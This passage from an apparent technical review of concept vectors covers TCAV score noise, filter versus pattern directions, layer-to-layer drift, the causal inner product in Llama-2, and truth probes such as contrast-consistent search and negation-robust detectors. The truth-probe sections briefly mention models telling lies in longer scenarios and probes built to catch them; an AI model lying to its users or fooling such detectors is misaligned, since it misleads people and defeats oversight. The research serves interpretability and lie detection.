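Suppose the derivative for a zebra photograph approaches 0.01 as the number of random photographs, N, grows, and its sampling noise has a standard deviation of 1/√N. The derivative is then negative in 46% of runs with 100 random photographs and in 16% with 10,000. If the limit is exactly zero, both signs are equally likely however large N is. Derivatives near zero also tend to change sign together, because they all depend on the same vector. If 200 out of 1,000 zebra photographs switched together, the score would jump by 0.2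 between runs. Its standard deviation would be 0.1, compared with 0.007 if they switched independently.

Some of the remaining noise in the scores seems to come from vectors that have not settled, so borderline photographs are probably not the whole explanation. In the table above, the score stays noisiest for the estimator whose vector settles least. In one layer of the film-review classifier, with 300 random examples, the fitted curves imply a standard deviation of 0.15 for the logistic-regression score but only 0.04 for the difference-of-means score.

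Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the difference of means, with as many random examples as possible, for users who need the vector itself for steering or removing a bias. It was the most stable estimator for a given computing time and is about 46 times faster to compute than logistic regression. For a TCAV score, they recommend splitting the random examples into several modest sets and averaging their scores, which divides the variance by the number of sets. The right numbers of examples and sets depend on the network and the layer.

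The averaged score is stable, but it can converge to a different value than a vector computed with far more data would give. For example, the photograph with a derivative of 0.01 would count as 1 with unlimited random examples, but it adds only 0.54 to an average over runs with 100 examples each.

### Weights that track noise

More samples also do nothing about the choice of estimator. Pahde and colleagues call a classifier's weights a filter and the difference of means a pattern. The two solve opposite regression problems. A filter predicts the concept label from the activation, and can use numbers that only cancel noise. A pattern predicts each number in the activation from the label:

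pattern = cov(h, label) / var(label)

For yes-or-no labels, this is proportional to the difference of means.

In the example with two-number activations at the start of the report, the pattern pointed along (1, 0) and the filter along (1, −0.8), 39 degrees apart even with unlimited data. An angle of that size can reverse a TCAV result. If the gradient of the "zebra" output were (1, 2) for every photograph, the derivative would be 1 along the pattern and 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 along the filter. The TCAV score would then be 1 with the pattern and 0 with the filter, and repeating the runs would not reveal the problem.

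Filters also depend on the units of the activations. Multiplying the first coordinate by 1,000 divides the filter's weight on it by 1,000, so the filter points along (0.001, −0.8), almost at a right angle to the concept. The pattern still points along (1, 0). Pahde and colleagues found that rescaling the activations before training brought filters closer to the true direction, but patterns were even closer.

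They also looked at which neurons had the largest entries in the pattern and filter vectors for a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions. The main neurons in the pattern responded to the timestamp, while several of those in the filter responded to unrelated features.

### Changing the photographs

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, computed vectors for 32 concepts in a network that classifies scenes such as bedrooms and corn fields. They computed two sets of vectors for the same network, each from a different public collection of labelled photographs, ADE20k or Pascal. Both sets detected the concepts well, with an average AUROC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. But the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for a concept was only about 0.08.

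| Concept | AUROC, ADE20k | AUROC, Pascal | Cosine between the vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ceiling | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| box | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| pole | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| bag | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| rock | 0.93 | 0.83 | −0.02 |

This network's activations have 512 numbers each, and the cosine between random vectors of that size has a standard deviation of 0.04. The average cosine over 32 concepts is therefore well above chance, but the cosines for "bag" and "rock" are not.

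Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the difference between the collections is the cause. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's photographs and 0.5% of ADE20k's, and Pascal's bedroom photographs tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed. Sampling noise must also contribute, because a concept that appears in 1% of Pascal's photographs has only about 60 positive training examples. Comparing two vectors from separate halves of ADE20k would show how much it contributes. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using photographs similar to the ones the network learned from.

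The choice of photographs without the concept also affects the vector. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, trained a network to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and computed vectors for the features that dermatologists look for. With random photographs as the negative set, the classifiers behind these vectors were only 50% to 65% accurate. Using photographs that experts had labelled as lacking the feature raised this to between 60% and 75%, but the vector for regular vascular structures was then most similar to the one for irregular vascular structures, the opposite feature. This is probably because both had the same negative set, so each vector partly represented the presence of any vascular structure. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that the TCAV scores for these features had no clear meaning, even though many were consistent across layers.

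### Related concepts and positions

A vector can also represent a concept that usually accompanies the intended one. Nicolson and colleagues showed this with synthetic pictures of coloured and textured shapes. When colour and shape were independent in the training data, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" had no positive association. When only triangles could be red, the vectors had a small positive association. When red and triangle always occurred together, the two vectors were almost as similar as two versions of the same vector.

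This affected the TCAV scores. One class was "striped triangles", so only stripes and triangles should have mattered. In the network whose training data had red triangles but no other red shapes, "red" also got a high score. The network classified all 2,374 test pictures of striped triangles correctly, so Nicolson and colleagues thought it probably didn't rely on colour. Perfect accuracy doesn't rule out reliance on colour, though, because every red shape in these data was a triangle. The vectors for concepts that exclude each other often had negative cosines, so a vector for "red" also stood for "not blue" and "not green".

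A convolutional network keeps separate numbers for each region of a picture, so the vector can depend on where the concept appears. When Nicolson and colleagues computed a vector from pictures with stripes only on the left, its entries for the right-hand side were close to zero. They used such vectors to test a network whose classes included "striped triangles on the left". Stripes on the left got a high TCAV score for this class, while the score for stripes on the right often did not differ significantly from chance. A vector computed from photographs with centred objects may therefore miss the same concept at the edge of a picture.

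### From layer to layer

TCAV gives a separate vector and score for each layer. Two vectors in different layers have exactly the same effect only if adding the earlier one always shifts the later activation by the later vector:

f(h + v₁) = f(h) + v₂ for every input

Here f is the part of the network between the two layers. Nicolson and colleagues proved that this requires f to be linear apart from a component that repeats exactly with every step of v₁. A real network is very unlikely to meet that condition. In ResNet-50, some error remained even when they optimised v₂ to match v₁.

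Even when layers don't agree exactly, they usually put the TCAV score on the same side of chance, which may be all a practitioner cares about. Nicolson and colleagues scored this agreement as 1 if all layers fell on the same side and 0 if they split evenly. The average was 0.84 for the synthetic pictures and 0.87 for ResNet-50. But 23% and 14% of the cases, respectively, scored 0.5 or less, meaning at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. In ResNet-50, a late layer indicated that stripes support "tiger" and "leopard", while earlier layers indicated no effect, although the classifiers for stripes were over 96% accurate in every layer tested. In the melanoma network, a ruler in the picture raised the cancer output according to one layer and lowered it according to another. Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing vectors in several layers and checking that related concepts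 have the expected cosines.

In language models, activations often have the same number of entries in every layer, so researchers can compare directions directly. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, measures the cosine between a concept's directions in neighbouring layers:

DS(l) = cos(v_l, v_{l−1})

A layer adds its update to the activation, so the difference of means after the layer equals the difference before it plus the difference of means of the updates. If the added part is perpendicular to the old difference and half as long, DS is 0.89. After four such layers, the cosine with the original direction is 0.64.

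Measurements for mathematical concepts are similar. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) reports cosines of 0.87 to 0.96 between adjacent layers in four models, and 0.58 to 0.79 between layers four apart. Every layer processed the same texts, so the layers shared sampling noise, which can make directions look more stable than they are.

Other directions change faster from layer to layer. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports that the cosine fell from about 0.5 for layers two apart to near chance for layers eight apart, again in four models. One direction, for a risk-taking persona, still had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 for layers 14 to 16 apart.

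Henry's companion paper, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), covers 17 concepts in 29 models. It divides each model's layers into segments, each around a peak in how well the concept's two classes separate, and compares the directions at the start and end of each segment. Their average cosine was 0.285, whereas estimation noise alone would have given 0.970. Henry proposed using the direction just after a segment, once it has stopped turning. This worked better than using the direction at the peak in 69% of cases, but better than using other layers at a similar depth in only 53%, which is no better than chance, so the advantage came from using a deeper layer rather than a settled direction.

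A vector from one layer can therefore be nearly useless a few layers later, and averaging vectors across layers can cancel much of what they have in common. The relations between concepts change much less. In the four models with mathematical concepts, the cosines among all the concepts had a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 between layers. Much of the change in direction is also common to the concepts. A single linear map, fitted on three quarters of them, raised the cosines for the remaining quarter from 0.58–0.79 to 0.79–0.91 across four layers. To compare two concepts across a whole network, it is therefore better to compute their cosine within each layer and average the cosines than to average the vectors first. In the risk-taking experiments, the results of the two procedures differed by a factor of about eight.

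## Word pairs in a language model, and which angles mean anything

A language model has a fixed vector for each token in its vocabulary and uses these vectors in its last step, when it predicts the next token. The mathematics of this step is simple enough that we can prove what a concept direction can do. It also shows that the cosine between two directions depends partly on convention.

The network turns the text so far, x, into a context vector λ(x), and each token y has a word vector γ(y) with equally many numbers. The probability of the next token is

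P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′))

where the sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, call the context vector an embedding and the word vector an unembedding.

### Two directions for one concept

Park and colleagues define a concept as anything about the output that can change while the rest stays the same. They specify each concept with counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of words that differ only in that concept. For male⇒female, these include king–queen and actor–actress. Two concepts are "causally separable" if they can vary independently. Male⇒female and English⇒French are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination of the two, but English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not separable.

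A concept has a direction among the word vectors if γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(actress) − γ(actor) and all the other differences are positive multiples of one vector, γ_W. This vector is automatically a probe. In the ratio of two probabilities the long sum cancels, leaving

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = a λ(x)·γ_W

with a positive number a that depends on the pair. A trained probe can also pick up accidents of its dataset, such as French texts being mostly about men. The word direction can't, because it comes from the pairs alone.

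Steering needs a direction λ_W among the context vectors, like the difference between "She is the monarch of England," and "He is the monarch of England,". Adding it should make "queen" more likely relative to "king" without making French more likely relative to English. Since each log ratio is a dot product, this means

λ_W·γ_W > 0, and λ_W·γ_Z = 0 for every concept Z separable from W

Garg and colleagues drew the same distinction between the vector used to read a feature and the vector that represents it, and nothing so far implies that the two are equal.

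### Why ordinary angles are arbitrary

The probabilities depend only on the products λ·γ. Take any invertible matrix A, replace every word vector γ with Aγ, and replace every context vector λ with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ. Each product stays the same:

((A⁻¹)ᵀλ)·(Aγ) = λᵀA⁻¹Aγ = λ·γ

The training objective depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same for both versions, but the cosines differ. Suppose each vector has two numbers, and the word directions for male⇒female and English⇒French are (2, 1) and (2, −1). If we multiply the first number of every word vector by s and divide the first number of every context vector by s, the cosine between the two directions becomes (4s² − 1)/(4s² + 1).

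| s | Cosine between the two directions |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 |

These four networks give identical outputs, but the concepts look closely related in one and opposed in another. The same change is possible in Llama-2, which multiplies each number of the context vector by a learned factor just before comparing it with the word vectors. Someone could adjust one factor and one column of the word table together without changing the outputs.

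Parallel differences stay parallel under any such change, so whether a concept has a direction does not depend on the coordinates. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a related theorem: under certain conditions, a linear property holds either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none of them. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) classifies other common measurements by which changes preserve them. Every invertible linear change preserves the dimension of a subspace. Only rotations and uniform rescaling preserve cosines and participation ratios, and only rotations preserve lengths, including the size of a steering vector.

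Probes and steering vectors change differently under a change of coordinates, as filters and patterns do in image classifiers. If activations h become Bh, a steering vector v becomes Bv, but a probe w becomes (B⁻¹)ᵀw. Computing a cosine between the two therefore requires choosing an inner product.

A single trained network has definite coordinates, so Yao and colleagues agree that its angles are facts about that network. But they want evidence that the angles recur across seeds and training runs before anyone attributes them to something more general.

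### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues choose the geometry by meaning. They replace the dot product with

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀMv

and require a matrix M that makes every pair of separable concepts perpendicular. Orthogonality is therefore part of the definition, not a discovery. The reward is that Mγ_W meets both conditions for a steering vector, so the same matrix converts every word direction into the matching steering direction, λ_W = Mγ_W.

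Finding M from the definition would take thousands of known concepts. Park and colleagues instead assume that how French a token is is unrelated to how female it is when every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. Formally, λ_W·γ and λ_Z·γ are uncorrelated across tokens. This narrows the choices for M but leaves one free number per dimension. They choose the simplest remaining option, the inverse covariance matrix of the word vectors, M = Σ⁻¹, and acknowledge that they have no principle for preferring it.

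Suppose the word vectors in the example have covariance diag(4, 1), meaning variances of 4 and 1 and no correlation. The directions (2, 1) and (2, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0.6, but their causal inner product is

(2 × 2)/4 + (1 × −1)/1 = 0

The steering vector for male⇒female is Σ⁻¹(2, 1) = (0.5, 1). For word pairs that differ by exactly these directions, adding it raises the log odds of the female word by 2, which multiplies the odds by 7.4, and leaves the odds of the French word unchanged. Adding the word direction, scaled to have the same effect on gender, would also multiply the odds of the French word by 3.3.

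The new product amounts to rescaling the space until the word vectors vary equally in all directions, which is known as whitening, and then measuring ordinary angles. (Researchers who compare truth probes use a similar correction, the Mahalanobis cosine.)

Park and colleagues checked their assumption by plotting the two scores for all 32,000 tokens of Llama-2. The scores were uncorrelated for separable concepts and correlated for others. But with M = Σ⁻¹, the covariance of the scores is

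γ_WᵀΣ⁻¹ΣΣ⁻¹γ_Z = γ_WᵀΣ⁻¹γ_Z

which is the causal inner product again. The check therefore repeats the measurement it was meant to support. What can be tested is whether these products are near zero for concepts that people judge separable, and larger for related ones.

### Twenty-seven concepts in Llama-2

Park and colleagues ran that test on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, with 27 concepts. Most were grammatical, such as noun⇒plural, and four were pairs of languages. Each concept had between 4 and 63 word pairs, with 11 for male⇒female. Both words in a pair had to be single tokens, which ruled out "princess", because Llama-2 splits it into "prin" and "cess".

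To test whether a concept's pairs share a direction, they left out one pair at a time, averaged the differences of the others, and projected the left-out pair's difference onto that average. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the left-out pairs aligned with the direction much better than 100,000 random word pairs did. The exception was thing⇒part, as in bus–seats. But random pairs are easier to beat than the scrambled pairs of Fournier and colleagues, because a general offset from countries to capitals is enough.

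Most concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, while the ten verb concepts and the four language pairs formed visible groups. Ordinary cosines showed a similar pattern in Llama-2, but they were high between the direction from frequent to infrequent words and many unrelated concepts, and low between English⇒French and both French⇒German and French⇒Spanish. The causal inner product corrected both errors. In Gemma-2B, only the causal inner product of the two reflected meaning.

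The French⇒Spanish word direction also separated the context vectors of French Wikipedia passages from those of Spanish ones, while the male⇒female direction did not. To test steering, Park and colleagues added the male⇒female vector to the context vectors of 15 openings that called for "king", such as "Long live the". This made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but did not change how likely "King" was relative to "king". At the highest strength, "queen" became the most likely next word after "Long live the", and "woman" was the most likely after "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a".

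The vector is added after the last layer, so the change in log odds is exactly the strength times λ_W·(γ(queen) − γ(king)). The steering test thus depends on the same kind of dot products as the comparison of concepts. It doesn't show what the vector would do in a middle layer, where the remaining layers would transform it. Park and colleagues leave the middle layers to future work.

Relying on word pairs also limits which concepts the method can handle. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no such pairs, and that one pair can fit several concepts. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds that the method can't handle features without a natural opposite, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

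### Why training might produce linear structure

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) studies a simplified model of language in which each token has a yes-or-no value for every concept and each context fixes some of those values. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open.

Contexts that leave gender open can already produce a shared direction. If gender is independent of everything else, a well-trained model gives every word pair the same log odds of female to male. Let Δ₁ be the difference queen − king and Δ₂ the difference woman − man. Then

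λ(x)·Δ₁ = λ(x)·Δ₂

for all such contexts, so the two differences can't disagree in any direction that these contexts span.

Independence is a strong assumption, and Jiang and colleagues found a different cause in contexts that fix gender. In these contexts, the wrong word should have probability zero. No finite dot product can achieve that, so training keeps lengthening the vectors. If the context vectors stay fixed, gradient descent (the standard training procedure) turns each word difference toward the direction that separates male from female contexts by the widest margin. That direction is the same for every word pair. If the context vectors also change, and all vectors start out perpendicular and equally long, λ_W and γ_W end up pointing the same way.

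This may explain why ordinary cosines work fairly well in Llama-2. When λ_W and γ_W coincide, the steering condition λ_W·γ_Z = 0 becomes γ_W·γ_Z = 0, which is ordinary orthogonality. So the training procedure may favour some coordinates over others, even though the objective permits any invertible change of coordinates.

In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between word differences for the same concept was at least 0.97, even when the concepts depended on each other. The cosines between word and context directions were about as high. In Llama-2, the difference between French and Spanish versions of the same sentences was closer to the French⇒Spanish word direction than to the other 26, but the cosine was much lower than in the simulations. The theorem about gradient descent covers a simplified part of training, and real vocabularies don't have a token for every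 combination of concepts.

### Orthogonality from random categories

Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the theory to categories such as "animal", which have no natural opposite. They tested it on more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words in hierarchies. One prediction is

ℓ_animal·(ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0

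where ℓ is a category's vector after whitening. Going from "animal" to "mammal" should add detail without making the output more or less about animals.

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) ran the published code on categories that should not show this structure. They tried joy and sadness, then five categories of random objects, then word vectors from an untrained matrix, and got similar results each time. They concluded that the orthogonality follows from whitening in a high-dimensional space. Whitening raises the participation ratio to its maximum, the number of dimensions d, so the typical cosine between unrelated vectors falls to about 1/√d, or 0.02 in Gemma-2B.

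Near-orthogonality between unrelated vectors would not by itself satisfy the prediction about animals and mammals, though. If ℓ_animal and ℓ_mammal were perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between ℓ_animal and ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal would be −0.71. The prediction also holds for nonsense because a category contains the words of its subcategories. Take three perpendicular word vectors a, b and c of length 1, and let their average m stand for the category. Then

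m·(a − m) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

whatever the three words mean. When every concept has its own texts, this overlap disappears. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* reports that the predicted orthogonality does not hold for mathematical concepts estimated from texts in this way, even with the estimator that Park and colleagues used.

The objection does not apply to all the results in the original paper. In an untrained matrix, queen − king and woman − man would be almost perpendicular, so the test with left-out pairs would fail, and random vectors would not group the language concepts together. Golechha and colleagues also argue that joy and sadness should point in opposite directions, and that making them perpendicular rules out steering both ways. But the word-pair account treats sadness⇒joy as one concept whose direction is the difference between the two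 vectors, and that difference exists whatever the angle between them.

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that a network trained to break word vectors down into a learned dictionary of directions found no coherent features without whitening. This gives some support to the idea that the covariance of word vectors captures meaning, but whitening may have helped only because it dampens a few dominant axes.

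Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, separated the two explanations. In 17 models, they tried to map concept directions from one language to another by whitening both spaces and rotating one onto the other. As a control, they kept the variances but replaced the axes with random ones. Whitening with the real axes beat plain rotation in 50.3% of cases, and whitening with random axes did so in 51.0%. The real axes had no advantage, but whitening helped so little that there was hardly any benefit to explain.

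*The Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), a University of Chicago dissertation that continues this line of work, derives the geometry from KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of output probabilities differ. The four networks in the table above have identical outputs, so this measure has the same value for all of them.

### Hierarchies in the middle layers

The work on WordNet covered only word vectors. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) looked for hierarchies of places, people, organizations, organisms and research topics in the middle layers of four Llama and Qwen models. For each level, they estimated a linear map from a member, such as Osaka, to its parent, Japan. They then ran the map backwards from the parents to get a vector for each one, such as "part of Japan". They tested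 the maps on branches left out of training, for example Asia and Africa after training on the other continents.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors picked the right parent for 52% to 93% of the test items, depending on the domain. Replacing one parent's vector with another's, for example to make the model place Paris in Germany, worked in 35% to 67% of cases. Performance peaked when the maps used about 150 to 250 of the several thousand dimensions. Maps from one domain often still picked the right parents in another, but using them to change the model's output mostly failed. The information that identifies a parent is therefore shared across domains more widely than the directions that change the output.

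Sakata and colleagues also compared the shapes of the five sets of vectors, using a method that doesn't require matching individual points. The distances between domains were typically 0.3 to 2.5, compared with about 4.3 between a domain and nouns from ordinary text. They concluded that the domains use different subspaces but arrange hierarchies in a similar form. Some of the similarity may come from the processing, because the domain vectors had all gone through fitted maps and averaging, while the noun vectors were raw activations.

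A difference of means can miss a hierarchy that the network represents. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, the vectors tracked how far apart two mathematical structures are in a graph of definitions, but not which of them includes the other. Texts about a structure scored no higher on its ancestors' vectors than on those of unrelated structures at the same distance (AUROC 0.49 to 0.55).

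Yet probes on the same networks distinguished true statements from near misses, such as calling the non-abelian group S₃ abelian, with an AUROC of about 0.85 in a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.98 in a 32-billion-parameter one. A difference of means also separated members of a structure from non-members, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.89, once it was computed from activations at the object's name in questions of the form "Is x a c?"

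### High-variance and low-variance axes

Acharya and colleagues also found that concept vectors tend to have little of their length along the principal axes on which word vectors vary most. They ran the words from Park's 27 concepts through the models one at a time and computed each concept's difference of means in the last layer. They then added principal axes, from highest variance to lowest, until the axes accounted for half of the concept vector's squared length. Those axes held 93% of the word vectors' variance on average, compared with 76% for random vectors. An analysis that keeps only the leading principal components can therefore lose much of a concept vector.

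Acharya and colleagues report this tendency in all 17 models, but they base that count on a score that is also negative for random vectors. In a direct comparison with random vectors, the tendency is clear in 14 models, practically absent in two small Llama models and reversed in OLMoE.

Differences between the word vectors themselves showed the opposite tendency in all four models tested, lying more along high-variance axes than differences between random word pairs do. Park's formula, λ_W = Σ⁻¹γ_W, would produce this contrast because it divides each component of γ_W by the variance along that axis. In the example with covariance diag(4, 1), the word direction (2, 1) has 80% of its squared length on the high-variance axis, and the steering vector (0.5, 1) has 20%.

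Acharya and colleagues suggest that the high-variance axes encode grammar. They trained classifiers to recognise parts of speech from either the top or the bottom tenth of the axes, ranked by variance. The top tenth did better in six of eight models, including Qwen3-4B, by 2 to 5 percentage points. The bottom tenth did slightly better in the other two, both Qwen2.5 models. These classifiers were 51% to 64% accurate, compared with 78% to 86% for classifiers using every axis, so grammatical information is spread widely across the axes.

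Steering results were similarly mixed. In one Gemma and two Llama models, adding the high-variance part of a concept vector made the models worse at predicting ordinary text than adding the low-variance part did. Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B showed no such difference, so restricting a steering vector to low-variance axes may protect fluency in some models but not in others.

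## Truth across subjects and tasks

No set of word pairs differs only in truth, so researchers look for a truth direction in the activations of whole statements. A truth probe separates true statements from false ones. If one probe worked for every subject and task, it could flag falsehoods in a model's output even where nobody can check the facts. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about whether such a general direction exists.

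### A search without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for the direction without telling their method which statements were true. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) relies on logic instead. If someone answers "Are cats mammals?" once with "Yes" and once with "No", exactly one answer is right. The method has four steps:

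1. Write out each question twice, once with each answer.
2. Record the last token's activation for both versions.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from every "No" version, so that the answer word alone no longer separates them.
4. Train a linear probe that turns the two activations into probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, by minimising the average of

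[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term discourages the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. It adds 0.25 to the loss for each question where both probabilities are 0.5, compared with 0.01 where they are 0.9 and 0.1.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions before the real one. This cut UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model stayed above 80%. The prefix didn't mislead most of the other models, so the evidence from this test comes from a single model.

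Any property that exactly one version of each pair has, such as being the answer the questioner expects, gives as low a loss as truth does. The formula also doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that step 3 removes the most prominent difference between the versions, but the next most prominent one need not be knowledge.

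### Statements with "not"

Probes trained on labeled statements can still learn something other than truth if it goes along with truth in the training data. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes, which were small neural networks, on a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model's activations for true and false statements about several subjects, such as animals and companies. The probes were 69% to 97% accurate on a subject left out of training. But on scientific facts with an added "not", such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they were only 37% to 41% accurate, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy to 53% to 60%.

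Marks and Tegmark found the same problem in Llama-2-13B when they compared statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" with their negations. In early layers, the direction that separated true from false statements was opposite to the one that separated true from false negations. The two directions were at right angles further on, and they aligned in later layers.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed a formula that can produce all three arrangements. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Then

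h ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

where μ is the average activation for the dataset, t_G is a general truth direction and t_P is a direction whose meaning depends on polarity, that is, on whether the statement contains a negation. Affirmative statements separate along t_G + t_P and negated ones along t_G − t_P. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular and have lengths G and P, the cosine between these two directions is

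(G² − P²) / (G² + P²)

It is negative when P is larger, zero when the lengths are equal and close to 1 when G is much larger.

Bürger and colleagues estimated both vectors, t_G and t_P, by least squares from statements about five subjects and tested them on a sixth. In Llama-3-8B, t_G classified affirmative and negated statements well, whereas t_P was accurate on affirmative statements but almost always wrong on negated ones. A detector based on the two vectors was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% on lies that models told in longer scenarios.

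That analysis used only layer 12. For *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (April 2026), Poulis, Crovella and Terzi trained probes in every layer of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities had an AUROC near 0 on the negated versions, meaning that they separated true from false almost perfectly but with the labels reversed. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked on both kinds of statement.

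Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variance each vector explained. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% and t_G 10%. At layer 12, they explained about 33% each, and in the middle layers t_G explained more than t_P. If these shares are proportional to squared lengths, the formula gives a cosine of −0.58 at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12. The two directions that Bürger and colleagues found are therefore equally important only at one stage of the network's processing.

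Marks and Tegmark raised the possibility that a probe trained on early layers detects how closely words such as "Paris" and "France" are associated. A strong association correlates with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones.

Larger or newer models seem to have less of this problem. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six subjects and tested them on the negations. The AUROC exceeded 0.5 for none of the subjects in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Simple and complex probes did about equally well in the stronger models, so Bao and colleagues attributed the failures to the language model rather than the probe. But they tested only one layer per model, and for Llama-3.1-8B it was layer 12, where the two vectors are about equally strong. So some of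 the failures may come from the choice of layer.

### From statements to questions

Two studies from 2025 reached opposite conclusions about transfer to other tasks. Bao and colleagues reported that probes trained on simple statements generalise to statements with "and" or "or", to exam and trivia questions, and to questions about a given passage. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, concluded that truth directions are specific to each task and mostly fail to transfer. Their experiments differed in nearly every respect:

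| | Bao and colleagues | Azizian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Simple statements on six subjects, with negations | One question-answering dataset at a time |
| Test data | Compound statements, questions and summaries | The other six datasets |
| Label | Truth of a statement or correctness of an answer | Correctness of the model's own answer |
| Main model and layer | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 12 | Qwen2.5-7B, last layer |
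| Standard of success | AUROC above 0.5 | AUROC of a probe trained on the test task |

An AUROC of 0.7 would count as success in the first study but as failure in the second if a probe trained on the test task reached 0.85. The labels also matter, because a model that answers wrongly often doesn't represent the right answer, so a probe can't read it from the activations. The probe may have to rely on signs of uncertainty instead, which could easily differ between arithmetic and biology.

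A truth probe can transfer to a new task and still accept most wrong answers. Bao and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B generate 20 answers to each trivia question and kept those that a probe trained on simple statements classified as true. This raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%. The probe kept 80% of all answers, so it must have accepted about 93% of the correct ones and 65% of the wrong ones.

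The failures in the other study were also partial. Probes transferred well among three datasets of general-knowledge questions, but not between these and datasets of biology or mathematics questions. When Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six datasets and tested them on the seventh, the probes accepted 34% of wrong answers as correct on average. A stricter cut-off reduced this to 9%, but it also reduced the share of correct answers accepted from 52% to 24%.

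The word "orthogonal" in the paper's title is too strong. It refers to cosines below 0.5, which most pairs of probes had. Each Qwen2.5-7B activation has 3,584 numbers, so a cosine of 0.5 is 30 times the standard deviation for random vectors. It is also the average cosine between the ten word pairs used to compute the gender direction.

Sampling noise also lowers these cosines, so a fairer baseline than 1 would be the cosine between two probes trained on separate halves of one task's data. Azizian and colleagues found that pairs of probes with higher cosines transferred better, but the correlation was 0.59, so the cosine accounted for only 35% of the variation in transfer.

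Comparing probes across prompts gives another reason to doubt the ordinary cosine. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on bare statements and on the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two probes were almost perpendicular. Yet for single facts and their negations, performance dropped sharply only in particular layers when one prompt's probe was applied to the other prompt's activations.

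Probes also transfer less well to harder tasks. In layer 25, a probe trained on single facts about cities worked on negations and on pairs of facts joined by "and", but failed on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. The activations do contain some information about the answer, since a probe trained on these counting statements reached an AUROC of 0.82. Probes did poorly on equations with two or three operations, even when trained on them.

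### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tried to reconcile these results in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They proposed that a network has truth directions of every degree of generality, from ones that work in every domain to ones that work in only one. A probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of them.

Their main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and five kinds of truth:

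- **definitional**, such as "A triangle has three sides";
- **empirical**, such as the boiling point of water;
- **logical**, such as inferences from "if A, then B";
- **fictional**, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor";
- **ethical**, meaning whether it is right to call a described action wrong.

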